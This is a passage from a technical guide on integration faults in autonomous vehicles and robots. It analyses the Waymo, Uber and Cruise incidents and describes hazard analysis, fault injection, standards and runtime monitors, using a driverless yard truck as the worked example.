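On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck in the middle turn lane was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and both collisions happened at low relative speeds. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) gives no exact speeds or distances.

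Waymo states that its software may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of a vehicle towed in this way, but doesn't explain why. The cause field in the recall form contains only "NR", for "not reported". Perhaps the prediction model had learned that a vehicle moves roughly in the direction it faces, or that a vehicle at that angle is about to leave the lane. If either guess is right, the towed pickup was an unsupported input.

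The alternative category is an unhandled wrong output. The pickup was already partly in the lane, so the planner could have kept clear of its measured position until it moved away, whatever the forecast. The choice of category would change the mitigation. Under the first, an engineer would add towed vehicles to the training data, which might not help with the next unusual combination, such as a long load that swings out on a bend. Under the second, the engineer would limit how much the planner relies on forecasts about objects directly ahead. That limit would need careful testing, because a car that never relied on forecasts would brake for every vehicle about to clear its lane.

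Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and filed the recall in February 2024. The company describes the remedy only as new software, so we can't tell from the repair which reading is right.

The second contact shows that one car's collision did not protect the next, which a single vehicle's log would not reveal. Cars with the same software share its weaknesses, so this is a common-cause failure across a fleet, although the cars were never meant to back each other up. A few minutes would have given staff very little time to diagnose the problem, but enough to warn other cars away from one pickup.

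### Two delivery drones and a crane

A similar repetition occurred on 1 October 2025, when two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Nobody was killed. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the mobile crane arrived at 5:30 a.m. and its crew erected it between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49 the operator felt an impact and stopped work. The second drone hit the crane while the operator was investigating the first impact.

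The crane had been standing for at least an hour and 49 minutes, so the drones' route was unsafe long before the first drone arrived. The failed assumption is otherwise uncertain, because preliminary findings cover what happened but not the probable cause, which comes in a final report. According to DroneDJ, an Amazon spokesperson said the company's own review had found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology. Amazon nevertheless added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes.

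Three classifications are possible:

| If the investigation found that ... | Category | First mitigation to consider |
|---|---|---|
| the route depended on an obstacle survey from before 7:30 | Timing fault | Survey more often, or reject an old survey |
| a learned detector met a crane unlike anything in its development data | Unsupported input | Avoid building sites, or extend the detector's training and tests |
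| a learned detector missed an ordinary crane, and nothing else kept the drone away | Unhandled wrong output | Add an independent check for obstacles |

The added inspections are weak evidence that an outdated survey caused the event. A company may choose inspections because it can introduce them quickly, whatever the cause. The spokesperson's statement also doesn't rule out an integration fault. For now, a careful record would list the event as unclassified, because forcing it into a category would make the taxonomy look more complete than it is.

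### What the events have in common

Leaving out the drones, the three road events contained nine faults by the test by repair:

| Event | Assumption that failed | Category | Another reading | Would the mitigation differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A new label means a new object. | Unhandled wrong output | Unsupported input | Yes |
| Uber | The operator will act during the pause. | Authority conflict | Unhandled wrong output | No |
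| Uber | The new system can replace the factory braking. | Authority conflict | None | – |
| Uber | One operator will watch the road. | Authority conflict | Change fault | In what comes first |
| Cruise | The tracked position is good enough to locate the impact. | Unhandled wrong output | Unsupported input | Yes |
| Cruise | The car may move after a collision without approval. | Authority conflict | Part of the fault above | Yes |
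| Cruise | The map has the right label for the lane's edge. | Other | Meaning mismatch | Yes |
| Cruise | Other road users won't push each other into the car's lane. | Other | Meaning mismatch | No |
| Waymo | The forecast for a vehicle ahead is reliable. | Unsupported input (inferred) | Unhandled wrong output | Yes |

The Uber and Cruise collisions each involved four faults. In both, a perception error became dangerous because another part of the system blocked, ended or replaced a safe response. Waymo published so little about the cause of its recall that only one fault is known, and there may be others.

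Authority conflicts account for four of the nine faults and unhandled wrong outputs for two. None of the nine is classified primarily as a timing fault, a change fault, a meaning mismatch or an interaction between AI components. The Cruise collision may have involved an interaction between learned components, but too much of the public description of the tracking and the impact estimate is blacked out to tell.

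Two of the nine faults (22 per cent) fell under "other", more than twice the 10 per cent limit suggested for the depot's own test. Nine faults are too few for the percentage to mean much, but the map label fault shows a gap in the classification. The category of unhandled wrong output covers only AI components, whereas a planner also needs a safe response when a map or another conventional source is wrong. Anyone whose vehicle depends on a map could widen the category to include such sources. The planner's failure to consider collisions between other road users would still fall under "other".

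A second reading would change the choice of mitigation for at least five of the nine faults, so disagreement between raters is useful. When two engineers choose different categories and each can name a repair, both repairs are often worth considering. Uber made both repairs in its own case, changing its software to keep the earlier positions and to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

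Many parts would probably have passed their own tests. Uber's radar detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, and the Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash if it had been switched on. Uber's one-second pause worked as designed. Cruise's software detected a collision, and the pull-over function followed the rule for a side impact. Waymo's prediction model may also have passed, if its test data contained no pickups towed backwards at an angle. A test of the whole Uber vehicle with a person walking a bicycle across the road would have had a good chance of revealing the problem, if the operator did not intervene.

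These events cannot show how common each category is. Investigators study accidents that killed or badly injured someone, attracted public attention or raised a new question, and companies decide how much to disclose about the rest. Between September 2016 and the Tempe collision, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with vehicles in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle. The Tempe collision, which led to a long public investigation, was not typical of the 38.

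Four cases would be far too few to generalize from even if they had been chosen at random, so the lack of a clear timing or change fault among them doesn't justify leaving those categories out of a yard truck's tests.

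## Finding integration faults before deployment and after updates

The Uber and Cruise faults came to light through crashes. The truck's owner can look for similar faults before anyone is in danger, in this order:

1. Analyse the hazards at every connection in the interface record.
2. Connect neighbouring components and test what passes between them.
3. Simulate the whole truck and inject faults.
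4. Test the real truck in a closed yard.
5. Repeat the affected steps after each change.

The checks that take the least effort come first, and each helps engineers choose cases for the next. A hazard analysis takes a few days and can cover accidents too dangerous to stage, but its results are informed opinions until someone tests them. *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations* (Reiter, Zeller and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines analysis with simulation. The analysis helps engineers pick which faults to simulate, and the simulation checks the analysts' subjective assumptions about how a failure spreads.

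### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) combines each item that passes through a connection with standard words for how it might go wrong. For the list of people that the detector sends to the tracker, the result might look like this:

| Guide word | What happens to the list | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late | It describes the yard as it was 0.8 seconds ago. | The truck brakes too late. |
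| Missing | It leaves out a person. | The truck does not slow down. |
| More | It contains one person twice. | The truck brakes for nobody. |
| Part of | It gives a position based on a rectangle that stops at the knees. | The person seems farther away. |
| Other than | It labels a person as a trolley. | The tracker is slow to add the person. |
| Intermittent | It loses a person for a few images at a time. | The truck speeds up in the gaps. |
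| Erroneous but credible | It places everyone two metres too far away. | The truck stops too close. |

In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding the last two guide words for autonomous systems and advise analysts to interpret the older ones with subtle perception errors in mind. "Erroneous but credible" is particularly useful for finding integration faults such as the two-metre offset.

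Analysts can use the method even before anyone has chosen a detector. But they usually consider one deviation at a time, so they can overlook spray that blinds the camera and the lidar together. They can also miss accidents in which every message is correct.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Once engineers know the properties of the actual components, Hawkins and colleagues suggest failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as a more specific method. An entry for the same connection could read:

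- **Failure mode:** the detector sends an empty list marked "valid" when it cannot read the images.
- **Cause:** a loose camera connector.
- **Effect:** after two seconds the tracker deletes the person it was following, and the truck speeds up.
- **Existing safeguard:** the lidar stop.

Many teams then rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. This number can be misleading. A possible death rated 10, 2 and 3 scores 60, while a scraped trailer rated 4, 5 and 4 scores 80. The truck's engineers should deal with the most severe effects first, even if other effects have higher risk priority numbers.

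*The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies the method to model development. The work comes from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland. It divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. For each step, a template lists possible faults and known remedies. For example, slow data collection can leave a model trained on data from the wrong season. If the yard truck's supplier collected pictures only in summer, the detector might miss people in bulky winter clothing.

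Schmitt and colleagues describe several connection problems that affect data on its way into training. Sensors may record the same moment at different times, a network may drop messages, and a firmware update may change a sensor's data format while the model is still in development. The same things can happen on a working truck. The remedies Schmitt and colleagues give include timestamps, resending lost messages, standard formats and comparisons between sensors.

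This version can reveal a fault introduced before the model existed, which an inspection of the finished connection might miss. But a team that examined only the model's development might never check what the planner does with an empty list. Both versions start from something that fails or is done badly, so they give little help when components that work correctly on their own interfere with each other.

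### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, examines the commands given within a system. Analysts first decide which accidents they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For every command, they ask when it would be unsafe and why the controller might give it anyway.

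The truck's planner can send the lidar stop a command to release the brakes. That command can be unsafe in four ways:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give it. | After braking for plastic sheeting, the truck stays put and blocks a fire lane. |
| The planner gives it when it should not. | The truck moves off towards a person whom the detector missed. |
| It comes too early or too late. | The truck moves before a person has cleared its path. |
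| It lasts too long or ends too soon. | The lidar stop stays disabled after the sheeting has blown away. |

To explain the second problem, the analysts ask how the planner would have to represent the yard. They find that it treats a valid, empty list as proof that the way is clear. This is the authority conflict that the other two methods tend to miss, because no component has broken its specification. The analysts can ask the same questions about people. For example, a manager who shortens the lidar stop's range is also giving a command, and the analysts can ask what feedback would show that it was a mistake.

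STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, and it can't analyse a connection that is missing from the diagram. It may also miss a numerical error. Analysts would find the two-metre offset only if they asked how the planner could be wrong about a distance and then considered where that distance is measured from.

For the truck, it makes sense to use guide words on every connection, FMEA on the components, and STPA on the few commands that can move or stop the vehicle.

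### Fault trees that include weaknesses

A fault tree shows how several causes combine, which none of these methods does easily. Analysts start from a hazard and work backwards to its causes, joining them with "or" if any one is enough and "and" if all of them must occur together.

Conventional fault trees contain failures, such as a broken camera, but a detector that misses a crouching person may not have failed in that sense. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) applies the term to incomplete specifications and inadequate performance. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, puts failures and functional insufficiencies into one diagram, the Component Fault and Deficiency Tree, so engineers can trace how either leads to a hazard.

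Invented numbers for the truck show why this matters. For each encounter with a person, let c be the chance that the camera is broken, m the chance that a working detector misses the person for too long, l the chance that the lidar stop fails, and s the chance that heavy spray blinds both sensors. If the other causes are independent, the chance of a collision is about:

P = (c + m) × l + s

Suppose c is one in 100,000, m one in 1,000 and l one in 10,000. A tree with only the two failures gives c × l, or one in a billion. Adding the detector's misses raises the result to about one in ten million. If spray blinds both sensors in one encounter in a million, the total is about 1.1 in a million, more than a thousand times the first figure.

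The value of m is hard to find because misses depend on light, clothing and posture and cluster in bad conditions. A tree without numbers is still useful for checking whether each weakness has a safeguard. Zeller tried the method on a self-driving toy vehicle, which makes the idea plausible but is weak evidence about its use on a full-sized truck.

### Testing connected components

An integration test runs two or more real components together and checks what passes between them. For the truck, engineers can place a dummy 10 metres from the front bumper and read the distance in the tracker. A reading of 12 metres reveals the offset that each team's tests missed. The engineers have to measure the 10 metres with a tape, because a value from either team's specification could contain the same mistake.

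Each field of the interface record suggests a test of this kind:

- **Coordinates:** put dummies near and far, to the left and right, to reveal wrong angles as well as offsets.
- **Delay:** drive past the dummy while the onboard computer is busy, instead of measuring with the truck parked.
- **Confidence:** replay images of half-hidden people and check which detections the cut-off removes.
- **Failure signal:** unplug the camera, then crash the detector, and check that the tracker registers "no result" both times.

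Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, interviewed developers from ten companies and surveyed 100 practitioners. They found that practitioners measure accuracy and also properties of the whole driving system, such as delay and consistency. Only about 5 per cent of the people they contacted completed the survey, and 54 per cent of the respondents worked at research institutes, so the survey is better evidence of which tests exist than of how many companies run them.

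### Why good model scores do not predict safe driving

A model-level test gives a model stored inputs and compares its outputs with the correct answers. A system-level test lets the model drive, so each output affects its next input. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares model-level testing to unit testing and argues that model-level testing cannot show how minor prediction errors lead to vehicle failure.

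Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared model-level and system-level tests of three public neural networks that steer a car using camera images. They tested each network in 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the model-level test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the system-level test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

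| Network | Passed the model-level test | Of these, failed when driving | Tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 of 90 | 40 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 75 of 90 | 57 | 63% |
| Komanda | 66 of 90 | 53 | 60% |

Of the 194 cases that passed the model-level test, 150 (77 per cent) then failed on the simulated road. Only two cases failed the model-level test but passed on the simulated road, and in both the road was too short for the car to drift any farther.

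The main cause was that small steering errors accumulated. In one scenario the steering error never reached 1 degree, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. As a rough check, a car travelling at 30 km/h with a constant heading error of 1 degree moves 1.5 metres sideways in about ten seconds. A test on stored images evaluates each image separately, so the drift never appears.

Some of the disagreement comes from the pass marks, since the first test used an average and the second used the worst moment. The networks also drove poorly, each failing at least 72 of the 90 scenarios. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which the first test would be enough, but found none in which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71 per cent.

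Newer results show that the choice of score matters. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published results for recent driving models. Across seven systems, the traditional score, which is the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, had a rank correlation of −0.36 with driving performance. Because a smaller distance is better, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. With only seven systems, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance.

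A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort into an overall score. Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance, where 1 would mean that both put the systems in the same order. One cautious system still fell from third place to fifth because it drove too slowly. A good ranking also doesn't make a system safe, since the one with the best driving score finished only 70 per cent of its simulated routes without an infraction.

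*DriveE2E* (2025) similarly found that, of five models, the one most accurate on recorded data did not drive best, although the least accurate one drove worst. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for such gaps. Recorded data contain the situations a human driver got into and miss those the model would create. Scoring a model against these data often counts a safe alternative path as an error, and the recorded road users cannot react to the vehicle. The survey recommends at least one test on recorded data and one in which the surroundings respond to the vehicle.

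### EAST: from published hazards to injected faults

Fault injection deliberately causes the rare errors that safeguards exist to handle, which may never occur in a simulation of normal driving. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a method for robots whose learned models turn camera images, and sometimes written instructions, into movements. They ran it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the robot and its surroundings.

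Tian and colleagues started with 107 reports of hazards or failures from 15 papers. Eight were ordinary task failures with no separate safety consequence, and five described features useful for analysis, such as where in the system a failure began. The remaining 94 fell into seven categories. They then kept only the 81 entries that documented harm or a dangerous condition that someone could check without knowing whether the robot finished its task. The category for confusing objects, roles or instructions shrank most, from ten entries to four.

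Six categories describe unsafe behaviour, such as collisions, dropped objects and actions in the wrong order. The seventh, with 38 of the 81 entries, describes a dangerous context, such as obeying a harmful instruction. An event can therefore belong to both the seventh category and one of the other six.

To turn categories into tests, the researchers looked for something in the simulation that they could change and a dangerous result that they could observe. This produced eight types of fault:

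- hiding an object from the camera
- removing the target from an instruction
- swapping the roles of two objects or arms in an instruction
- moving an object
- changing an object's friction
- overriding a gripper command
- delaying an arm
- changing the moment when one arm releases an object to the other

A single fault can test several categories, though most categories need more than one fault to test them. Before each run, EAST checks that the fault makes sense for the task. Afterwards, it checks whether the fault took effect, whether the robot encountered the intended danger, whether it broke a safety rule, and whether it finished the task. Without the first two of these post-run checks, engineers could mistake a failed injection for evidence that the robot is safe.

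#### What the runs found

In the first experiment, Tian and colleagues injected 1,600 faults, 200 of each type, into six handling tasks with two learned control models. The robot met the intended danger in 1,230 runs, breaking a safety rule in 699 (44 per cent of all runs) and no rule in 531. The other 370 runs ended in an ordinary task failure. Mistimed handovers were the worst fault type, with a safety violation in all 200 runs.

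A second experiment compared ways of choosing tests, with 600 attempts each:

| Method | Valid tests | Safety violations | Distinct kinds of violation | Combinations of task, model and fault tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 | 27 | 74 of 74 |
| Random choice of suitable faults | 546 | 197 | 39 | 59 to 63 |
| Fixed rules | 600 | 248 | 8 | 12 |

EAST was the most systematic method, but random selection found more kinds of violations. A team with a limited budget could cover every connection once and then choose the remaining tests at random.

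In 82 of EAST's 515 valid tests, the robot completed its task despite a violation. In one case, the researchers changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot first released the container in the wrong place, but later met the test's success criterion. The yard truck could likewise deliver a trailer on time after passing far too close to a worker, so its tests need separate results for the delivery and the truck's distance from workers.

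The violation rates are harder to interpret. Five very different faults each led to 67 or 68 violations in 200 runs, so the task or the model may have caused many of them. Runs without an effective fault produced no safety failures, but by EAST's definitions a run counts as a safety failure only if the robot has met an injected danger. Those runs therefore can't show how often the same unsafe movements would happen without a fault. Engineers testing the truck should apply the same safety rules to normal runs and compare the rates.

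### Faults to inject into the truck

The seven categories of integration fault suggest at least one test each:

| Category | Fault to inject | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning mismatch | Add two metres to every distance. | The truck still stops short of the person. |
| Timing fault | Hold images for 0.8 seconds but give the lists current timestamps. | The truck stops in time at its top speed. |
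| Unsupported input | Replace the camera images with snowy ones. | The truck does not treat an empty list as a clear yard. |
| Unhandled wrong output | Delete a person for three seconds. | The truck does not speed up towards the person. |
| Authority conflict | Send a valid, empty list during a lidar stop. | The truck stays where it is. |
| Interaction between AI components | Cut off a person's rectangle at the knees. | The planner does not act on a forecast that the person is running away. |
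| Change fault | Run the new detector with the old movement predictor. | The truck drives at least as safely as before. |

The engineers should run each test with the lidar stop on and then, in simulation only, with it off. Otherwise the lidar stop could hide a dangerous planner. The three-second deletion is longer than the tracker's memory because a shorter gap would test only the case the tracker's developers had already considered.

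Fault injection shows how a system responds to a chosen fault, but not whether that fault is already present or how often it will occur. If the simulator's developers put the virtual camera on the front bumper, the real two-metre offset will never appear in the simulation, however many faults the engineers inject. Engineers also cannot inject a fault into a connection that is missing from both the inventory and the simulation. EAST's results come entirely from simulation, and Tian and colleagues point out that contact forces, sensing and controller timing can differ on a physical robot.

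### Trials with the real truck

A trial checks those physical details. The engineers can start with a soft dummy on a moving platform in an empty yard, then repeat the most dangerous simulated cases at low speed. If braking distances or delays differ from those in the simulation, the engineers should correct the simulation and rerun the affected cases.

The engineers also need to check the truck's internal data, because the truck can stop successfully despite a fault such as the two-metre offset. They should count how often the lidar stop activated or the safety operator had to intervene.

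Trials can't establish that a rare accident is rare enough. If the truck hits the dummy in 1 per cent of crossings on average, it still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 crossings without hitting it (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The case for safety on a busy site must therefore also rely on the earlier steps.

### What current guidance requires

In July 2026, the University of York published version 1.1 of SACE, which revised the stage on verification, or showing that a system meets its safety requirements. For this stage, Hawkins and colleagues require a strategy, a detailed plan, a log of what the team did and a record of the results. The log must include problems, how the team fixed them and decisions made during testing.

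The plan has to justify the choice of tests. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the tests cover every safety requirement, the expected scenarios, rare but dangerous events, and enough combinations of operating conditions. The team must also explain why the test site or simulator is similar enough to the place where the system will operate. The team can also use mathematical proof, but Hawkins and colleagues advise caution and additional testing, because a proof applies to a model of the system that may leave out something important.

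Two ISO documents cover road vehicles. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), has separate parts on verification and on validation, which checks that a system is safe in its intended use. It also covers field monitoring, repairs and changes during operation, and has an annex on AI. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its topics include safety requirements, data quality, system architecture, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument.

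A driverless tractor that never leaves a private depot may fall outside ISO/PAS 8800, though its owner could still use the standard as a guide. SACE is not limited to road vehicles. Schmitt and colleagues criticise existing and emerging standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, for requiring safe machine learning without prescribing specific techniques for the whole development process. Teams therefore have to choose and defend their own methods of analysis.

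SACE covers only the work before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the failure analysis whenever they change the design to remove a hazard, because the change may create a new one. The same reasoning applies to updates after deployment.

### Choosing tests after an update

A workable rule after an update is to identify every recorded assumption that the change affects and retest the components each assumption connects. Repeating every test would be safest, but few teams have the resources to do that after every update. Testing only the changed component takes less work but misses change faults.

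Under ISO 21448, a supplier can develop a component without knowing the final vehicle, provided that it documents its assumptions about how the vehicle will use the component. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) calls these assumptions integration requirements. The supplier lists them with the component's known weaknesses and the conditions that trigger those weaknesses. After an update, the supplier and the vehicle's manufacturer can review each item on the list.

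For the truck, the rule would lead to tests such as these:

| Change | Assumptions it touches | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new detector draws rectangles only around the visible part of a person | The lower edge marks the feet; scores and delays stay the same | Positions of half-hidden dummies, cut-offs, and timing under load |
| The speed limit rises from 15 to 18 km/h | A list up to 200 milliseconds old is recent enough | Stopping distance with the oldest acceptable list |
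| A technician replaces the camera | The angle, lens and image rate match the settings | Dummies at measured points, by day and night |
| A new library resizes images | The model receives images prepared as in training | The same stored images through both versions |

If a test shows that a component's output has changed by more than the next component can tolerate, the engineers retest the later components in order. The new detector shifts the reported positions of half-hidden people, so the engineers retest the tracker, then the movement predictor, then the planner. They can stop at the first component whose output stays within its recorded limits, provided that they have checked difficult cases as well as the average.

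The rule depends on a complete record, and a link like the one between Apollo's lane lines and obstacle positions is easy to leave out. The depot should therefore keep a small set of scenarios that test the whole truck and run them after every update, even if the update seems to affect nothing else.

A language model that an outside company runs can change without notice, so it needs a different trigger for retesting. The depot could send it the same 50 instructions before each shift and compare the resulting no-go areas with the approved ones. If any differ, the dispatcher can enter no-go areas by hand until someone finds out why.

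## Choosing a mitigation for each fault category

A mitigation must either restore the assumption that failed or keep the truck safe while that assumption is false. Most of the mitigations below are conventional engineering, such as written definitions, clocks, simple checks and rules for control of the brakes. Nearly all of them sometimes stop the truck unnecessarily.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for people who work on such systems, published five objectives for tolerating faults around a learned component. The system has to stay safe when:

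- something that supplies the component's input fails, such as the truck's camera
- the input is inconsistent with the training data, as in snow
- a fault occurs inside the component, for example when a hardware error flips a bit in the model's memory
- someone attacks the component, perhaps by tampering with its training data
- the component's output is wrong

The Safety Critical Systems Club's five objectives do not prescribe a design, and the Club cautioned that they had a stronger basis in theory than in practice. Its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) has the same aims, and a new assurance case should cite that edition. The five objectives do not directly address conflicts over control or data that two teams interpret differently, and the Club deals with updates separately. The seven fault categories therefore need a wider set of mitigations.

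### Meaning mismatch: checked interface contracts

An interface contract puts the written record of a connection into a form that software can check. Each list from the truck's detector would include its units, its coordinate frame and the version of the definitions it follows. The tracker would reject any list in which one of these was missing or unexpected. These checks take almost no computing time. The main drawbacks are the hours that two teams spend agreeing on definitions and the stops when someone updates only one end of the connection.

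A list can pass the check with a false label, for example if the detector's output code marks distances as "from the front bumper" without subtracting the two metres. The truck can catch this error by comparing the detector's distances with the lidar's as it drives. Suppose the two normally differ at random, with a standard deviation of half a metre. If the differences are independent, their average over 25 people has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1 metres, so a constant two-metre error would stand out clearly. Comparing sideways positions in the same way would reveal a camera that points one degree off.

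The comparison must be independent of the code it checks. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) warns against giving a monitor data that the AI component's own pipeline has already processed, because the pipeline then needs as much assurance as the monitor. If the truck's comparison used the camera's settings file to line up the two sensors, it would inherit any wrong angle in that file.

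For the assurance case, the teams need a record that both teams have approved, tape measurements of the dummies, and a test in which the tracker receives lists with each field altered in turn. They should also keep the results of the running comparison, since a technician can introduce a new offset long after the tests.

### Timing faults: time stamps, deadlines and heartbeats

The detector should stamp each list with the time the camera took the image, so the tracker can reject old ones. The tracker also needs a deadline after which it treats a list as missing. Designers often add a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running.

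*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes how such deadlines were set for a full-size driverless racing car. The car begins a gradual stop if no satellite position arrives for 500 milliseconds. At a typical racing speed of 40 m/s, it covers 20 metres in that time, the longest distance the team considered safe to drive on an estimated position. The limits for radio links are much longer because the car has to pass through areas with poor reception. It can go 10 seconds without a heartbeat from the team's base station and 25 seconds without a signal from race control.

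The truck's engineers can work out a deadline in the same way. At the proposed limit of 18 km/h, with a person 8 metres ahead, the truck must start braking within 0.6 seconds of taking an image. The tracker accepts lists up to 200 milliseconds old, then waits 300 milliseconds for another before it registers "no result". The newest image could be 500 milliseconds old by then, which leaves 100 milliseconds for the planner and the brakes to begin the stop. If measurements show that they need longer when the computer is busy, the engineers have to shorten the wait or keep the old speed limit.

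In one recorded run, the program that chose the racing car's best source of position data crashed. After 500 milliseconds without a heartbeat from that program, a health monitor began supplying positions in its place. When the program that produced the positions also crashed, the monitor ordered a gradual stop. Harder and colleagues had too little track time for rigorous testing and present one recorded example for each of three kinds of fault. The examples show that the monitors can work, but not how often they miss faults or raise false alarms.

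Heartbeats don't show whether a program's results are any good. The detector could keep sending them while images pile up in its queue, so the truck also needs to check capture times. This requires synchronised clocks, because a camera clock that runs 150 milliseconds ahead makes every image look 150 milliseconds newer than it is. Fenn and colleagues point out that a monitor can also get out of sync with the component it checks. If the truck is travelling at 15 km/h and compares a list of people with a lidar scan taken 100 milliseconds later, the truck has moved 42 centimetres in between, and the monitor may report a false disagreement.

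The evidence for this category comes mostly from measuring the longest delay under full load at top speed, the greatest difference between clocks, and the truck's response when a tester stops each program in turn.

### Unsupported input: health checks and detection of unfamiliar data

In their model arguments for the assurance cases of autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish three kinds of monitor, which they call guards. An environment guard checks whether conditions suit the AI component, a health guard checks the state of the model, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs or outputs stay within a permitted range. Large differences in the environment are the easiest to detect. A photocell can detect that a drone is flying in bad light, and the truck could use a precipitation sensor and a thermometer to detect probable snow.

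HALO includes a simple health check of this sort. The racing car normally uses a position estimate that combines several sensors and updates 100 times a second. In one recorded run, the standard deviation of this estimate rose to 35.2 centimetres, just over the limit of 35. The standard deviation of the satellite data was still only 8 millimetres, so the software switched to them. Satellite data update 20 times a second, so a car travelling at 40 m/s covers two metres between updates instead of 40 centimetres, and the car slows down to allow for this. The check depends on each source reporting its own accuracy correctly, and learned detectors often report high confidence when they are wrong.

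Other methods compare each new input with the development data. The simplest the Club describes stores the lowest and highest value of every feature and rejects anything outside that range. This check can miss unusual combinations of features. For example, if the development data included dark images and high-contrast images but none that were both, the check would still accept a dark, high-contrast image. Engineers can instead measure the distance to the most similar development image, but they must justify a maximum distance. They can also train several models from different starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning, which takes several times the computing power.

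Bloomfield and colleagues describe a health guard that makes small changes to the most influential parts of an input and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the answer deserves less trust. This method cannot replace an environment guard, because all the altered versions of a snowy image are still snowy, and the model may give the same wrong answer for each of them.

Fenn and colleagues object that many detectors of unfamiliar input are themselves learned, which makes the monitor as hard to assure as the component it monitors. A sensible compromise for the truck is to use simple sensors for conditions that people can name in advance, such as snow, darkness and a dirty lens. The engineers could add a learned detector of unfamiliar images, provided that it can only make the truck more cautious and can never permit a higher speed.

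When a guard rejects an input, the Club suggests replacing it with the last good value, a constant safe value or a value from another source, or else treating the component's output as invalid. In a busy yard, the last good list of people is useful for only a couple of seconds. A constant safe value would be a person directly ahead, so using it amounts to stopping.

None of these guards is likely to help when a worker is mostly hidden behind a pallet on a dry day, because the image looks ordinary. An assurance case should therefore list each excluded condition and state how often and how quickly the guard detects it, and how many false alarms the guard raises. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that testing a confidence measure may take more varied data than testing the model itself.

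### Unhandled wrong output: checks and a simple safe channel

The Club expects even the best learned component to make errors orders of magnitude more often than conventional safety-critical software, so the rest of the system has to tolerate them. It gives three example architectures:

- A conventional checker examines each output and triggers a rerun if it finds an error.
- Several different components do the same job in parallel, and a vote or an average combines their outputs.
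- An AI channel runs alongside a simple conventional channel that is always safe but performs poorly, and a safety switch chooses between them.

A rerun can correct a transient hardware error. It is less useful when the truck's detector misses a person, because a deterministic model produces the same output for the same image. The checker would have to wait for the next image or alter the current one. It would also need a way to detect the miss, but a checker that could recognise people reliably would make the detector unnecessary.

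The safe channel suits the truck better. Whenever a check rejected the detector's output, the switch would limit the truck to 5 km/h and rely on the lidar stop to protect people. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and the same braking as before, the truck stops within about 80 centimetres at 5 km/h, compared with 4.7 metres at 15 km/h. Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping completely, which the two teams had planned to do when the detector had no result, but each trip would take up to three times as long while the limit applied. The limit is acceptable only where the lidar can detect everyone the truck might hit at that speed.

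#### False alarms

A checker that judges ten outputs a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour. If it wrongly rejects one correct output in 10,000, the number of false alarms is:

10 × 3,600 × 1/10,000 = 3.6 an hour

A truck that stopped at every false alarm would make 36 needless stops in a ten-hour day. Reducing that to one needless stop in 50 hours of work would require the checker to raise 180 times fewer false alarms, or one in 1.8 million outputs.

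Waiting for a second rejection has a smaller drawback. If the truck reacts only when the checker rejects two of the last three outputs, and false alarms are independent, it reacts wrongly about once in 1,400 hours. The rule adds at least 0.1 seconds of delay, during which the truck travels 42 centimetres at 15 km/h. But false alarms cluster, just as misses do. If low sun causes them for several seconds at a time, the rule removes hardly any, and the engineers need to find out what the checker is reacting to.

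HALO uses a similar rule for overtaking. The car may move back in front of a rival only after a set number of its most recent distance measurements put the rival at least 30 metres behind. In a recorded run, the perception software lost track of the rival while the rival was still ahead, and several times reported it safely behind. If the car had acted on a single measurement, it would have moved across too early. The rule made the car wait until the measurements settled at about 53 metres.

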